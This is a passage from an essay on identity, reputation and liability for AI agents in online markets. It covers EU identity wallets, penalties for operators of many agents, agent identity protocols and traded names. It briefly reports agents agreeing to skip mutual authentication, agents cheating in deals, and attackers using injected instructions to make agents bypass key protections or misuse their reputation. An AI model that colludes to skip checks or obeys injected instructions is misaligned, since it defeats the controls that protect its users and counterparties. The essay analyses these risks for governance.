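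Enrolment is the difficult part, as Porcelli (2026) explains in *Clear Human Web*. The company World scans people's irises and reports about 18 million verified people, but its system depends entirely on one private operator and a biometric measurement. The Idena network had everyone take a test at the same moment, but some participants rented their keys to others. Porcelli would instead use the digital identity wallets that every European Union country must offer its residents by December 2026, since the state already ensures that each person has only one set of identity data.

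In Porcelli's design, a registered issuer checks the wallet and blind-signs a fixed number of tokens, and a website accepts each token for one visit. This limits a person's visits but doesn't give them a reputation. Suppose a person gets 30 tokens per period, and a site allows ten pages a minute for an hour per visit. That person and all their programs can fetch at most 18,000 pages in the period. But the site can't connect one visit with the next, so a seller who cheats with one token can return with another, for up to 30 visits in total.

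A market that wants lasting records would need per-site pseudonyms, which the European wallets don't yet provide in a usable form. The wallets can create a separate pseudonym for each website, but Porcelli notes that the current design must let users hold several on the same site and delete them. The European Commission's planners acknowledge that no limit on pseudonyms can work while that is possible. Until the design changes, users of a state-backed wallet can still reset their identities freely.

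### One operator with thousands of agents

Limiting each person to one agent would defeat the purpose of having agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that personhood schemes don't carry over directly to agents, because an agent's uniqueness would have to depend on its model, operator and claimed capabilities. Cooperation in a market, though, only requires identifying which agents have the same operator, so that their conduct can be treated as one record.

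The number of agents can grow without anyone noticing. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can currently create further agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which they act. The paper calls an agent and all the agents that derive their authority from it a *collection*. A shared record would have to cover the whole collection, or an operator could cheat through a short-lived helper agent.

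Such a record can fail to deter large operators if one bad mark puts all of an operator's agents in bad standing for the next round. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents that each make a mistake in 1 per cent of deals. At least one agent will make a mistake in 63 per cent of rounds, so even an honest operator will usually be in bad standing. Cheating with all 100 agents at once then gains the operator about 100 and adds only about 66 to the expected punishment, because the punishment was already likely. With the payoffs and turnover used earlier, this rule deters cheating only for operators with fewer than about 60 agents.

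A proportional penalty works for operators of any size. If three of an operator's 100 agents cheat, other members defect against its agents 3 per cent of the time in the next round. Each offence raises the operator's payoff by 1, and the penalty lowers it by 1.8 on average. Deleting the three agents doesn't help, because the offences are recorded against the operator. If the operator shrinks to a single agent, the remaining penalties have to carry over to that agent until it has served them all.

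But an operator that plans to disappear can still use all its agents to cheat on its last day. Limiting how many agents each operator can run reduces the damage. A new operator might run five agents at first and more as its record grows, going through this restricted period once rather than separately for each agent.

Courts could impose shared liability where ratings are too weak a deterrent, but scholars disagree about how strict it should be. *Acting with AI* (2026) would make an operator's liability depend on how much autonomy it knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior for strict liability, under which the principal pays for the harm without proof of fault, and several principals, such as a developer and a deployer, can be liable together. Strict liability fits the deterrence condition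 better, because an operator that profits from its agents' cheating and pays only when somebody proves carelessness has a reason not to look closely at what they do. Xu expects full liability to make operators control their agents tightly, and would start with it and gradually shift to insurance and stakes.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "A-corp", a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. It would hold its own money, and its actions would have legal force only if they carried its digital certificate. The managing agent could give subordinate agents narrower permissions, such as the right to spend up to 100 dollars. A victim could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets even if the human owner had done nothing wrong. Arbel and colleagues expect its managers to guard the certificate carefully, because agents need money and computing power for almost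 any goal. But an owner could found a new A-corp after ruining an old one, so the public registry would have to show every company each person had owned.

### What an agent could prove by December 2026

By late 2026, several organisations had built or proposed ways to identify agents, mostly for purposes other than reputation. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the digital identity consultant Flanagan (2026) reports that three separate groups discussed the subject at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan adds that most of the problems are decades old and that agents bring them back at greater speed and scale.

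Payment companies had moved faster. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. A protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises how agents check out. These schemes help a shop confirm that a customer authorised a purchase. They are less useful to a buyer who wants to know whether an unfamiliar seller has cheated under other names.

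| Scheme | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which company's automated client sent a request | IETF working group with a first draft |
| Agent Payments Protocol | That a user authorised a transaction | Published by Google |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent's identity, to a merchant | Published by Visa |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | What an agent's operator states about it | Published by Google |
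| ERC-8004 | Which account holds the agent's token | Running on several blockchains |
| EU identity wallet | That a state has identified a person | Law in force, wallets due in December 2026 |

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent's provider, which is often the wrong party to hold to account. If millions of customers run agents through one AI company, their requests may all carry that company's signature, so a shop could punish one cheat only by blocking all of them. The Paypers' *SEON expands Know Your Agent tools for AI agents* describes a fraud-prevention product that checks these signatures and uses device and behaviour signals for agents that don't sign.

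The AIMS proposal comes closer to what a reputation system needs. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that AIMS credentials bind each agent to a human or organisational owner and leave a trail that auditors can follow. But agents don't always use the checks they have. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an experiment in which two language-model agents sometimes agreed to skip authenticating each other.

Governments had written few rules for agents. In August 2026 the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The European wallet rules cover people and organisations, and from 24 December 2026 anyone requesting data from a wallet must register first. Registration protects residents from intrusive websites, but it would burden a small marketplace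 that only wanted to check its sellers. The UN General Assembly had scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

Biometric Update also reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

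Checking everyone has drawbacks. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require websites to verify visitors' ages, which found that a single provider serves over 60 per cent of the sites that do so and often requires face photos and identity documents. South Korea once made large websites verify every commenter's identity, but its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012 because less intrusive remedies existed. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* also argues against broad identity checks on AI customers, and recommends trying higher penalties and better-funded enforcement first. These objections are stronger against checks on ordinary users than against asking agents that take other people's money for a certificate, which need not reveal a name.

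Some agents will never identify themselves, because they work through their user's own browser and look like the user. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, therefore recommends both checks on the agent and limits on the action, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result.

### Stolen, sold and rented names

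The better an agent's reputation, the more reason others have to steal its identity. Agents typically hold secrets that anyone can copy and use, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) warns that an attacker can persuade an agent to bypass the controls protecting those secrets. Someone who steals an established agent's key can cheat others and damage that agent's reputation. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping keys in hardware that never releases them and having a person sign the limits of what the agent may do. This makes theft harder, but Hu and colleagues note that an attacker who slips instructions into an agent's input can misuse its reputation without holding the key.

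Owners may also sell their names. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, skilled sellers can sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, the chance to sell a name privately gives people a reason to cooperate until they leave.

That second effect could help with agents that are about to shut down. In the dues model with one member in ten leaving per round, a veteran's name is worth 1.11 to a newcomer because it lets the newcomer avoid a bad first round. A departing veteran that stays honest can therefore sell its name for up to 1.11. Cheating in its last deal would gain it only 1 and spoil the name, provided that the bad mark appears before the sale. Cheats don't benefit from buying a replacement name, because it costs them as much as the dues they avoid.

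The result depends on all deals being the same size. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, so somebody could buy a name that had sold thousands of one-cent forecasts and use it to steal a 10,000-dollar order. Because the blockchain shows the transfer, buyers could disregard the name's earlier record. But then nobody would pay for a good name, and its owner would again have nothing to lose in the last deal. One compromise is to keep the old record but limit the size of deals for a while after a transfer. Owners could still avoid that limit by handing over the private key, which leaves no trace, instead of the token.

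People also rent out their certified names. Idena's participants rented out their keys, although Friedman and Resnick had expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their true identities. In Porcelli's design, nobody can tell a rented token from one that its owner uses, but each person has only a limited number to rent out.

For an operator that could otherwise get new names for free, the rent on a borrowed credential becomes $F$, the cost of starting again. If people with no other use for their credentials lend them for 5 dollars, and the market treats new names no worse than old ones, certification deters only frauds worth less than 5 dollars. Making lenders pay for the damage would raise the rent, but the blind signature prevents victims from finding the lender. Holding lenders liable would therefore require an issuer that can trace a name back to its owner, perhaps only on a court's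 order.
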